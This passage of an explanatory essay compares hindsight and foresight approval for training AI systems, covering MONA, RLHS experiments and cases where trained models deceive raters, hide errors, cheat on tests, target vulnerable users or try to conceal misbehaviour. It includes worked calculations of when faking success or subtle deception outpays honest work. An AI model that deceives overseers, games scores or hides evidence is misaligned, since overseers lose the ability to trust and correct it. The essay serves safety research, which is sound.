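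In the courts, the same bias encourages too much caution instead. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the standard theory of accident law assumes that courts' errors are random. If courts consistently overestimate how foreseeable accidents were, people will spend more on precautions than they are worth. Courts see conduct that led to an accident, but rarely the same conduct when it did no harm. An AI developer who reviews only the incidents that users report would make the same mistake and train an overcautious system, while one who rates every episode by its outcome may train a reckless one.

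More episodes don't help with ratings that come too early or never come, since each new episode repeats the error. They don't help with hindsight bias either, but a change of procedure might. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that the jury decides on negligence before it learns the outcome, but they doubt that anyone could hide the accident from a jury. A developer can hide an outcome from a reviewer more easily. One reviewer could study the results and revise the estimated odds, and a second, who hasn't seen how the case ended, could use those odds to rate the choice. The second reviewer would be giving foresight approval with a better forecast, and would miss any harm that the first had failed to pass on.

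## How hindsight judgement rewards steering the outcome

Luck, late harm and hindsight bias can mislead an overseer even if the AI does nothing to bring them about. Steering comes from the AI's own actions, and training on hindsight endorsement can make it more common. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training rewards the AI according to the verdict the overseer gives after she has seen the result.
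2. Her verdict depends on what she has observed by then and on her state of mind.
3. The AI's actions can influence both.
4. Training reinforces whatever raises the verdict, whether or not it also improves the result.

If all four hold, training will reinforce influence over the verdict wherever the AI finds that easier than doing well.

The first premise describes what it means to train on hindsight endorsement. A developer can avoid it only by using the verdicts for something other than training the AI, such as checking an overseer's forecasts. The second premise is hard to dispute, since an evaluator can't mark an AI down for a loss she has never heard of. The main disagreement is about how much of the evidence an AI can influence, and how often influencing it is easier than doing good work.

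Suppose an agent succeeds honestly at a task with probability $p$, and the overseer rates a success 10 and a failure 0. The agent can also fake a success. The fake fools her with probability $d$ and earns 10, but earns −10 if she notices. Faking pays better on average if

$$10d - 10(1-d) > 10p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d > \frac{1+p}{2}$$

If the agent succeeds nine times in ten, faking success is worthwhile only if the fake works more than 95% of the time. That threshold falls to 60% if the agent succeeds one time in five, and to 50% if the task is impossible. The incentive to fake is therefore strongest on the hardest tasks, where the overseer may also be worst at telling a real success from a false one.

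Foresight approval and hindsight judgement both reward an AI for influencing the judge. Hindsight judgement also rewards it for controlling later events, which is the incentive MONA is meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues write in their blog post that rewarding outcomes over long periods gives an agent more reason to pursue things that help with almost any goal. For example, if the factory owner rates her purchasing agent on the year's profits, control of the accounting software would help the agent get a good rating whatever it buys.

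### Bad means and false appearances

An AI can get a good hindsight judgement by reaching a result the overseer likes through means she would reject. Suppose the factory's agent needs parts by March and gets them by threatening to publish a supplier's private messages. The parts arrive on time and work well, so the result is real. The owner would refuse to endorse the threat, but only if she learned of it. Similarly, the imagined agent that sends ransomware earns real money by means its overseer would reject.

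An AI can also shape the evidence so that a bad result looks good, as the purchasing agent did in Action D when it recorded its loss in an account the owner never checks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* formally defines this as deceptive inflation. An agent shows deceptive inflation, relative to an alternative way of acting, if its observer overestimates its results by more on average and also scores it higher. The owner overrates Action D by 22 points but does not overrate Action C, the odd-looking but excellent one. She also rates D at 12 and C at 10, so D meets both conditions relative to C.

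In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) saw both kinds of steering emerge in training. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

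In one simulated environment, a user asks whether he should do something harmful for the first time, such as try smoking. He then makes his choice, lives through the experience and rates the chatbot's later messages, so the rating is partly a hindsight verdict. The researchers made the harmful choice lead to a good experience, which could raise the ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, and users made the harmful choice much more often. They did enjoy themselves, but they had decided on advice that hid what they needed to know. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The ratings also come too early to reflect most of the damage from smoking, which happens decades later.

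In another environment, the user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

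A later verdict would expose the false claim, because the traveller would find out at the airport. But a traveller who stays home because of the remark about the weather never learns that the booking had failed, and may even be grateful for the advice. Waiting therefore helps only against steering that the judge can later discover.

The two kinds of steering often occur together. An agent that has threatened a supplier has a reason to delete the messages, and deleting them shapes the evidence too. But each kind needs a different defence. An owner may uncover the threat by asking how the agent got the parts delivered on time, but she needs a measure of profit that doesn't come through the agent to find the hidden account.

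### How capable an AI has to be

Williams and colleagues' results suggest that, in simple cases, an AI doesn't need to be very capable to learn to steer the outcome. In their training method, new behaviour arose only through random variation in what the chatbot wrote, and the original model behaved almost entirely well in most of the environments. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot didn't have to plan anything, because training strengthened whatever came before a good rating. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

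These chatbots learned behaviour that took only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly. According to Williams and colleagues, the reward tampering that Denison and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 was also very rare and followed a carefully designed sequence of training tasks.

Longer schemes probably require an AI that understands its situation. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to an essay on the danger of an AI takeover, describes an imaginary AI called Alex that knows people are training it and works out what will earn reward. The essay said that the models of its day lacked the creativity and situational awareness for this. Situational awareness means a model's grasp of what it is and what is happening to it, and on this point at least, the essay is now out of date. METR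 (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it.

METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. It defined cheating as gaining from faults in the test or from strategies that the task disallowed. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions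 also affects how often a model cheats.

A more serious case followed in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.

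The agents that first tried to cheat in that test had usually received an impossible task by mistake. This is the $p = 0$ case in the calculation above, where faking needs the least chance of success to be worthwhile.

Both reports are good evidence that agents can reach, or at least look for, whatever determines their score, but weaker evidence that rewarding results teaches them to do so. The agents were taking tests at the time, and neither investigation compared models that had learned from outcomes with models that had not.

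An automatic score also differs from a person's considered verdict. METR checked how GPT-5.6 Sol had got its results and, following its usual practice, counted cheating as failure, which lowered the estimate by a factor of more than 20. An overseer who investigates a result before endorsing it can undo much of what an agent gains by gaming a score, but only in the cases she detects.

### Keeping the evidence out of reach

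If the overseer could observe results in a way the AI can't affect, the third premise would no longer hold for the evidence she sees, though the AI might still influence her state of mind. An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how much this can help. The model that learned to convince people of wrong answers was trained on an imperfect reward. The researchers also trained a model on a perfect reward, given only when its answer to a reading question was correct or its program passed every test. This model became correct more often, while people's approval of its answers rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its reward didn't depend on how well it explained its answers, so its explanations were unconvincing and people often said they were unsure.

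The reward protected the people here because it measured what the designers wanted and the model, which could only write answers, couldn't change the answer key. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also used automatic scoring, but an agent that can run programs on a computer may find a way to reach the scorer. The result is also a reason for caution about human judges, because training on their approval would have done little to favour the model that was right more often.

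Most goals can't be checked against known answers, so a developer might look for better judges instead. Cold Takes describes a chain in which an AI called Alex talks to eight-year-olds while eleven-year-olds rate its honesty, then talks to the eleven-year-olds while older pupils rate it, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching and decide that honesty is safest. Cold Takes argues that this would stop some kinds of deception, but that Alex would realise the chain has to end. It could then behave as if the best available judges were rating it and exploit only the errors they share. If the medieval Church had trained Alex with its finest scholars as judges, Alex would still have learned to tell them what they already believed.

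Requiring Alex to justify its claims has a similar limit. In mathematics and physics, a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. But in policy or economics, the judge has to weigh less conclusive arguments, and the most persuasive one isn't reliably correct.

Delaying the rating is another protection, because lies tend to come out. The factory owner's agent gains from Action D only if she has less than one chance in eleven of finding the hidden account before she rates the action. Suppose she has a 10% chance of finding it each month. After a year she will have found it with a probability of 72%, and D's average rating will be about −4, far below the 10 for C. But the agent is still working during that year, and if it keeps tidying the accounts and cuts the monthly chance to 0.5%, she has only a 6% chance of finding the hidden account within the year. D then averages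 10.7 and beats C, and she would have to wait about 20 months for C to come out ahead. Delay therefore protects her best when the agent can't keep working on the evidence.

The records of what the AI did need the same protection as the accounts. Cold Takes notes that if Alex got into the computer that stores its past actions, it could correct its wrong predictions after learning what had happened. A judge who compared those predictions with events would then think Alex was an excellent forecaster. Cold Takes considers such tampering more speculative than playing on people's biases, because the opportunities may be rare, people would find it alarming, and discovery might bring a large penalty.

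### What penalties teach

An overseer can also try to discourage steering by penalizing it whenever she catches it, but whether this works depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose honest work gets a reward of 4. A crude deception gets 10 if she misses it, but she catches it 90% of the time. A subtle one gets 9 if she misses it, and she catches it 5% of the time. If she gives −50 to any deception she catches, the crude one averages −44 and the subtle one 6.05, so training favours the subtle one over honest work.

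More generally, if a deception earns $g$ when it works, honest work earns $h$ and she catches the deception with probability $q$, the penalty has to be larger than

$$\frac{(1-q)\,g - h}{q}$$

For the subtle deception this comes to 91. If she also mistakenly penalizes honest work 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about 115. For a deception she never catches, $q$ is 0 and no penalty is large enough.

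The calculation assumes that the AI already knows of the subtle deception. If it has only tried the crude one, it may return to honest work after a penalty and never find the subtle one. It might also learn a general habit of not deceiving. Cold Takes considers setting traps, in which Alex seems able to get away with fraud or hacking but loses reward if it tries. It accepts that traps would probably make Alex less likely to attempt either, even in some cases where Alex would have succeeded, because Alex can't always tell a trap from a real opportunity. But Cold Takes expects a capable enough Alex to keep learning to look honest, and to act dishonestly when confident that nobody would catch it.

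Williams and colleagues' results support both sides. They had a second model read the training conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In one version, they also trained the chatbot away from the removed conversations, in effect penalising it for them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. In two other environments, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

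The harmful behaviour was also hard to detect after training. In simulated therapy conversations, where users rated each reply on the spot, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. Adding ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm.

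Farquhar and colleagues point out that to patch a deployed agent, a developer must notice the bad behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious damage, even if its work can't easily stop. When steering succeeds, the overseer doesn't notice the bad behaviour, because they have seen the result and believe it is good.

This makes a clean record hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible, since a developer who finds and reports them would probably notice worse tendencies too. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review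 changed none of its conclusions.

METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Penalizing incriminating thoughts in training would push the model to stop writing them down, and investigators would lose one of their best ways to find out how it reached a result. Without that penalty, developers will sometimes read about a bad intention and have to correct it another way.

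## RLHS: feedback given after a simulated outcome

When an overseer waits for real results before judging an AI, some harm happens first, and a capable AI can use the time to influence the evidence. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) is meant to avoid both problems by immediately showing a predicted result to the person rating a chatbot. Liang and colleagues presented an early version at a workshop in 2024, released the full paper in January 2025 and published it in a conference volume in July 2026.

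### The forecast inside ordinary feedback

Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the chat is guessing how the purchase will go, and she bases much of that guess on what the assistant told her. Training on such ratings typically produces what Liang and colleagues call "positive illusion", in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good points and omits or downplays bad ones. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

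Other research supports the idea that ratings contain forecasts. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), people can prefer one unfinished piece of behaviour to another before either has earned any reward, because they imagine how each will probably continue. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly traces flattery to the preferences people express, rather than to mistakes in the model that learns them.

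A customer may read every word of her conversation with the chatbot and still mispredict how the purchase will go. This problem differs from the one in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, where the person can't see everything the AI did. A more complete log would help the factory owner find her agent's hidden account, but she couldn't learn from it that the new supplier's parts will fail in a year.

### One round of training

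Suppose a customer wants a television that can play 3D films. The shop's chatbot can see the full specifications of the three sets on sale, but she can't. She asks it questions, then buys a set or leaves without buying. Under ordinary RLHF, she would rate the chatbot now. Under RLHS, a world model (a model that predicts what will happen next) first simulates the outcome of her decision, such as whether the set she bought plays 3D films. She then rates the service based on both the conversation and the outcome, and the developer trains the chatbot on her rating.

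In the experiments, a language model played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions and said which shop's service it found more satisfactory. Each comparison became one training example. The experiments mainly used two training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate model to predict the customer's preferences, then uses that model's scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

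In one published example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three televisions on offer could play 3D films, and the customer bought the cheapest. That set's specifications didn't mention 3D. A chatbot trained on simulated hindsight pointed this out and recommended the \$1,475 set.

### Whose beliefs decide the value

Liang and colleagues define the foresight value and the hindsight value of a conversation in almost the same way. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind when the conversation ends, including what she now believes and what she will do about it. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether the set she likes plays 3D films. $U(s,z)$ is the average value she will get if the world is $s$ and she acts on $z$, with later value shrunk by $\gamma$ as in the earlier formulas. The foresight value averages over her own beliefs $b$:

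$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

The hindsight value averages over the probabilities $w$ that the world model gives:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Her state of mind $z$ appears in both formulas because it determines what she buys. In the hindsight formula, it no longer affects the estimate of how well a given purchase turns out.

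Suppose the \$953 set can't play 3D films, and a purchase is worth 1 if the set plays them and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot claims the \$953 set plays them, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, so her foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest answer would lead her to buy the \$1,475 set, which she might value at 0.8 because she had hoped to spend less. (These beliefs and values are invented for illustration.) Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. Hindsight ratings reward honesty, because a world model with the correct facts assigns −1 to the purchase she makes after the lie and 1 to the purchase she makes after the honest answer.

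The simulation can only run for a limited number of steps, and the resulting error is at most the bound given earlier. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case of zero steps. With the same figures as before, the bound is then 9 out of a possible 10, which barely constrains the error.

They also apply the bound to a rater who doesn't always pick the better option. In the standard model of such a rater, she prefers a course of action that is better by $D$ with probability

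$$\sigma(\beta D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent she is. If $\beta = 1$ and $D = 2$, a rater who saw all the consequences would choose the better course 88% of the time. For one who sees 10 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the figure lies between 24% and 99%. With 50 steps, it lies within about half a percentage point of 88%.

The theorem doesn't cover outcomes that the simulator gets wrong. Suppose the simulator misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.1. Over 50 steps, the errors can add up to almost 1 for each course of action, so a comparison between two could be wrong by almost 2. A longer simulation would not reduce that error.

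*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that run small businesses. Training them on a score for restocking single items raised their daily scores but lowered profit over 90 days. The daily score left out how one morning's orders affect later mornings through delivery fees, ageing stock and the cash that all the orders share.

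### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three invented settings, in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, so the chatbot sometimes didn't know the answer to the customer's question.

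The chatbots were based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. In the main experiments, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and served as the world model. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They kept another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

A fixed rule sets the true utility of each decision. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. In the television example, buying the \$1,475 set scores 1 and buying the \$1,807 set scores 1,475/1,807, or 0.82.

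Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility in all three settings, while training on simulated hindsight improved true utility. The final averages for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting were as follows, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training algorithm | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
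| PPO | After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no decision scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked what they needed. They would have been better off leaving the shop. A company that looked only at satisfaction would still have preferred this chatbot, because it got mostly top ratings.

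Simulated hindsight raised utility above zero, but only to a modest 0.18. Some scenarios may have had no suitable option, which would limit their best possible score to 0. The chatbot scored 0.06 lower when its own smaller model simulated the outcomes, but that gap is no larger than the two reported margins of error combined.

These results come from partial hindsight, in which the rater learns only some of the facts about the outcome, as people usually do. With oracle hindsight, in which the rater learns all of them, satisfaction aligned with true utility. Partial hindsight with PPO left a gap of 0.23 between the two.

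One published conversation shows what partial hindsight may miss. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot, which was trained on partial hindsight, told her the \$950 model was the only option that met her requirement, and she bought it. Her purchase scores 0.81 under the rule, but she paid \$180 more than she had to. If she learned afterwards only that the racks were adjustable, she would have no reason to complain.

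### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested two chatbots with people. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. They recruited 200 participants online, gave each one a shopping scenario and a requirement, and randomly assigned them to one of the chatbots. Ten people used each chatbot in each of the ten scenarios.

Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about the price, and received answers the chatbot had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether the item met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to calculate a regret rate.

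| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical for the two chatbots, so a company that asked customers at the end of the chat could not have told the good adviser from the bad one. Those early ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but not for the other.

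The study is good evidence that the hindsight-trained chatbot gave better advice in this kind of shop, but weaker evidence about how hindsight affects people's judgement. Participants spent about five minutes on an invented purchase with a requirement the researchers had given them, and "hindsight" meant being told whether they had met it. Participants in the same scenario read the same prepared answers, so 200 ratings contain less independent evidence than 200 separate conversations would. But the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better in the scenario averages.

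People who bought nothing learned nothing new before they gave their second rating. Some may have left because the chatbot wrongly told them that no item was suitable, and they had no way to discover the error. This may partly explain why the hindsight-trained chatbot's rating held steady at 3.7. It can't be the whole explanation, because an average utility of 0.43 is possible only if at least 43% of its customers bought something suitable.

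The same gap could affect training. If a chatbot talks a customer out of buying, the world model may have no outcome to simulate that could count against the advice. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips once it could no longer falsely claim success. A developer could close the gap with a fuller form of hindsight that also simulates what would have happened if the customer had bought something.

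### What the chatbots learned besides shopping

Liang and colleagues also gave the Llama-3-8B chatbots standard tests unrelated to shopping. When tested on spotting invented facts in answers to questions, the original model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training on simulated hindsight. On a broader set of questions about invented facts, the average scores were 0.44 for the original, 0.43 after immediate ratings and 0.50 after simulated hindsight. The hindsight-trained model also changed its answers slightly less often to suit a user's stated preferences.

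Most of these differences are small, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The clearest gain was on privacy. When asked for private email addresses, the original model refused 62% of the time, the model trained on immediate ratings 58%, and the model trained on simulated hindsight 71%. Liang and colleagues take the results as a sign that honesty learned in the shop carries over to other settings. But a chatbot that has learned to say that something isn't specified may have become more reluctant to answer in general, which would also explain the refusals, and more simply.

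A second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the ordinary RLHF models. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers rewrote the 1,200 shopping scenarios so that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had an unspecified value for it, and counted how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature. When the item lacked it, the rate of these claims rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after training on immediate satisfaction. When the value was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

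The training seems to have changed what the models said more than what they could work out. The researchers estimated a model's belief from the probability it gave to each answer to a multiple-choice question about the facts. After training, the models were much more likely to claim that an item had a feature even when they gave that a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

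The study also measured which kinds of misleading talk harmed customers most. Paltering means saying things that are literally true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Before RLHF, it lowered a customer's utility by 0.49 with the other kinds held constant. Afterwards it lowered utility by 0.89, making it the most harmful of the four kinds studied. A customer who sees how the purchase turned out would catch paltering that a reviewer checking each sentence for truth would miss. This gives some support to judging by outcomes, although the study compared models only before and after ordinary RLHF and did not test simulated hindsight.

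### Can the chatbot exploit the simulator?

Liang and colleagues claim that even if the world model is inaccurate, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. They leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt to keep its predictions independent of what the chatbot says.

The claim holds for one important kind of steering. Under immediate ratings, the chatbot can raise its reward by making the customer falsely believe that a television plays 3D films. Under RLHS, that belief may still lead her to buy the television, but the simulated television won't play 3D films, so the chatbot no longer gains from misleading her about the product.

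But the chatbot still influences which outcome the world model simulates, because its advice affects what the customer buys. Suppose a shop sells a sturdy laptop, worth 6 to its owner over three years, and a stylish one worth 3 because it tends to break. The world model learned mostly from reviews written in the first month, so it puts the sturdy one at 6 and the stylish one at 8. Customers who buy the stylish laptop then see better simulated outcomes and give higher ratings, so training strengthens whatever advice led them to buy it. The chatbot's advice drifts towards the choice that the world model overrates, even if the chatbot never lies or changes the world model.

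This argument is based on how the training works, and the RLHS experiments didn't test it. The chatbot still reached a positive utility when its own model simulated the outcomes, which suggests that ordinary inaccuracy does little damage. But outcomes in the shop were easy to predict, because they depended on whether the chosen item had a listed feature, and the customer chose from only three items. A harder test would introduce an error about one brand into the world model and measure whether the chatbot came to recommend that brand more often.

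The closest evidence comes from a different task, proposing experiments in AI research. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model on this task while a second model predicted the reward each proposal would earn. When they kept the predictor fixed, the gap between predicted and real reward rose sharply after step 64 of training and reached about 2.0 by step 96. When they corrected the predictor with real results during training, the gap stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128. This shows that training can move a model toward proposals on which a fixed predictor is less reliable, and that correcting the predictor with real results can keep it more accurate. No person rated anything, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a chatbot's advice.

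Errors in a simulator are easier to catch than errors in a customer's beliefs, because a developer can compare the simulator with real outcomes before training and look for products it overrates. She can't check customers' beliefs this way, because the chatbot changes them in every conversation.

Simulated feedback can also be more useful than real feedback. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), an agent practised office tasks with a model that imitated the software. It scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications and 34.5 on tasks involving three, while an agent that practised with the real software scored 60.8 and 28.6. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, whereas the simulation explained what had gone wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. A simulated customer could similarly learn why a laptop broke,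 which a real customer may never find out.

The rater still judges the service with both the outcome and the conversation in mind, so charm may continue to raise the rating. A chatbot could also excuse a bad outcome in advance, for example by saying that the laptop suits careful owners, so that the customer blames herself when it breaks.

### Models in place of customers

No person rated the conversations used to train the chatbots. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer by showing ten of the training scenarios to people, with 30 participants for each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out the participants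 who disagreed.

Other work suggests that simulated and real users can disagree when more than facts is at stake. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared the two in situations where the person and the AI had partly different goals. A warmer AI got better ratings from language models, but real users rated it as less truthful and felt less successful in reaching their goals. Transparency made the AI seem less warm to the models and warmer to the users. There is much more room for such differences when someone asks for advice about a career or a marriage than when a shopper only needs 8K resolution.

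Liang and colleagues name personalized simulation as a next step, since the same outcome can be worth more to one user than to another. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to build personalized simulated users. A model writes a description of a person from a real conversation, and several simulators use it to re-enact the conversation. Judges compare each imitation with the original and point out errors, and the model then revises the description. This makes the simulated user speak more like the real one, but the two may not regret the same purchases.

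### Longer simulations and real delays

The RLHS experiments simulate one decision and one consequence. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a world model may not capture a multi-stage process, and they propose simulations that adapt as events unfold. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe a proof-of-concept framework that projects how a model's advice on matters such as public policy or healthcare could spread through society over time. They also provide 100 scenarios that test whether a model can foresee indirect harm from requests that look harmless. Checking a forecast of effects on society would be much harder than checking whether a television plays 3D films, so the simulator's errors would matter more.

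*ReLiveGym* (2026) replaces the world model with a replay of several weeks of real events, during which agents make commitments and later find out how things turned out. In one version, the agent keeps a record of its past commitments, what actually happened and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another, three agents start together, and the researchers drop the weaker ones on day 2 and day 7. Agents can't exploit simulator errors because the outcomes are real, but selection after two days can favour an agent that gambled and got lucky. A replay also can't show what the agent's own actions would have changed.

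Other work from 2026 uses "hindsight" in a narrower sense that doesn't involve anyone's endorsement. *RELACE* (2026) has an agent's own model score an action the agent has already taken, once with the final outcome in view and once without it. The change in score estimates how much credit the action deserves. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a "hindsight teacher" reassesses each action after seeing its real consequence and the agent learns to imitate the reassessment. These methods help an agent learn which of its actions mattered for a task, but they don't help a developer find out whether the task was worth doing for the user.

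Getting feedback on real outcomes requires asking users later, which companies rarely do. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, explains that ratings from a single session are cheap to collect and easy to optimize, while companies rarely measure longer-term results and would find it hard to turn them into a frequent training signal.

A small trial suggests that the later answers would differ. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation as soon as it ends. If someone asked for travel ideas and a booking email arrives days later, it asks whether she would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of the 182 conversations it recorded led to a second rating. The ratings differed most on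 trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to what they had since learned, for instance by checking other sources, and not just to the passage of time.

The result is exploratory because the study had only eight participants, and the change in trust only just reached statistical significance. The email that triggers a second rating also doesn't prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but a developer would need ratings like these to check whether a simulated customer's regrets match a real customer's.

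## Approval built from predicted or simulated outcomes

MONA's overseer never sees what an AI's action led to, while RLHS shows the rater a simulated result before she judges. Many methods fall between a pure forecast and a real outcome. An overseer can predict how an action will turn out, ask a better forecaster, run a simulation, or wait to see what happens. Her rating depends more on the outcome as she moves from predicting toward waiting.

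Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of building approval, listed roughly from safest to least safe. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to bring higher measured reward but less safety, because training can then find strategies that are harder for people to understand.

### Six sources of approval

In the safest version, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves of an action to the extent that it would help her. The AI earns reward only for being useful to her, so the main drawback is lost performance. If the factory's purchasing agent proposes a delivery schedule that only the agent could manage, the owner gives the schedule no credit.

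Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too strict, because the overseer must be able to carry out a whole plan before she can approve its first step. They expect a looser version to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. In this version, the overseer assumes the agent will continue the task and estimates how useful its action is, without seeing what it does next. The agent earns reward for any step she can see is useful, but also for steps she overrates, such as the contract with the cheap supplier. She can ask it to explain a step before she rates it, though this makes single-step hacking more likely.

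The overseer can also rely on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a forecast. The agent then earns credit for plans that the predictor understands, even if the overseer doesn't. This is risky because the predictor answers only the question she asks. In the loan task, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4, while one that uses it can score close to 1. Suppose the overseer asks a market to forecast that score. Traders who notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality will push the price from about 0.4 towards 1, but they have no reason to mention the broken rule, so she rewards the hint without knowing it is there.

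This can happen even if nobody has looked at an outcome. If the predictor reasons soundly and knows everything the agent knows, the agent expects the forecast to match the final score, just as it could expect an informed overseer to reward the right choice of box. It therefore expects as much reward for preparing a hack as it would if the final score were its reward. In conversation with Lindner, Filan made the related point that if approval is the expected value of the actual reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA therefore protects the overseer only if her predictor fails to foresee the hack's reward, or foresees it but doesn't count it.

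The other three sources use outcomes directly. The overseer could finish the task herself, in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and use the reward she gets as the approval. The agent then gets high approval for leaving her in a position to score well. This rules out hacks that she would almost never carry out, but not those she might complete without realizing it, so the agent gains by starting such a hack and nudging her to finish it.

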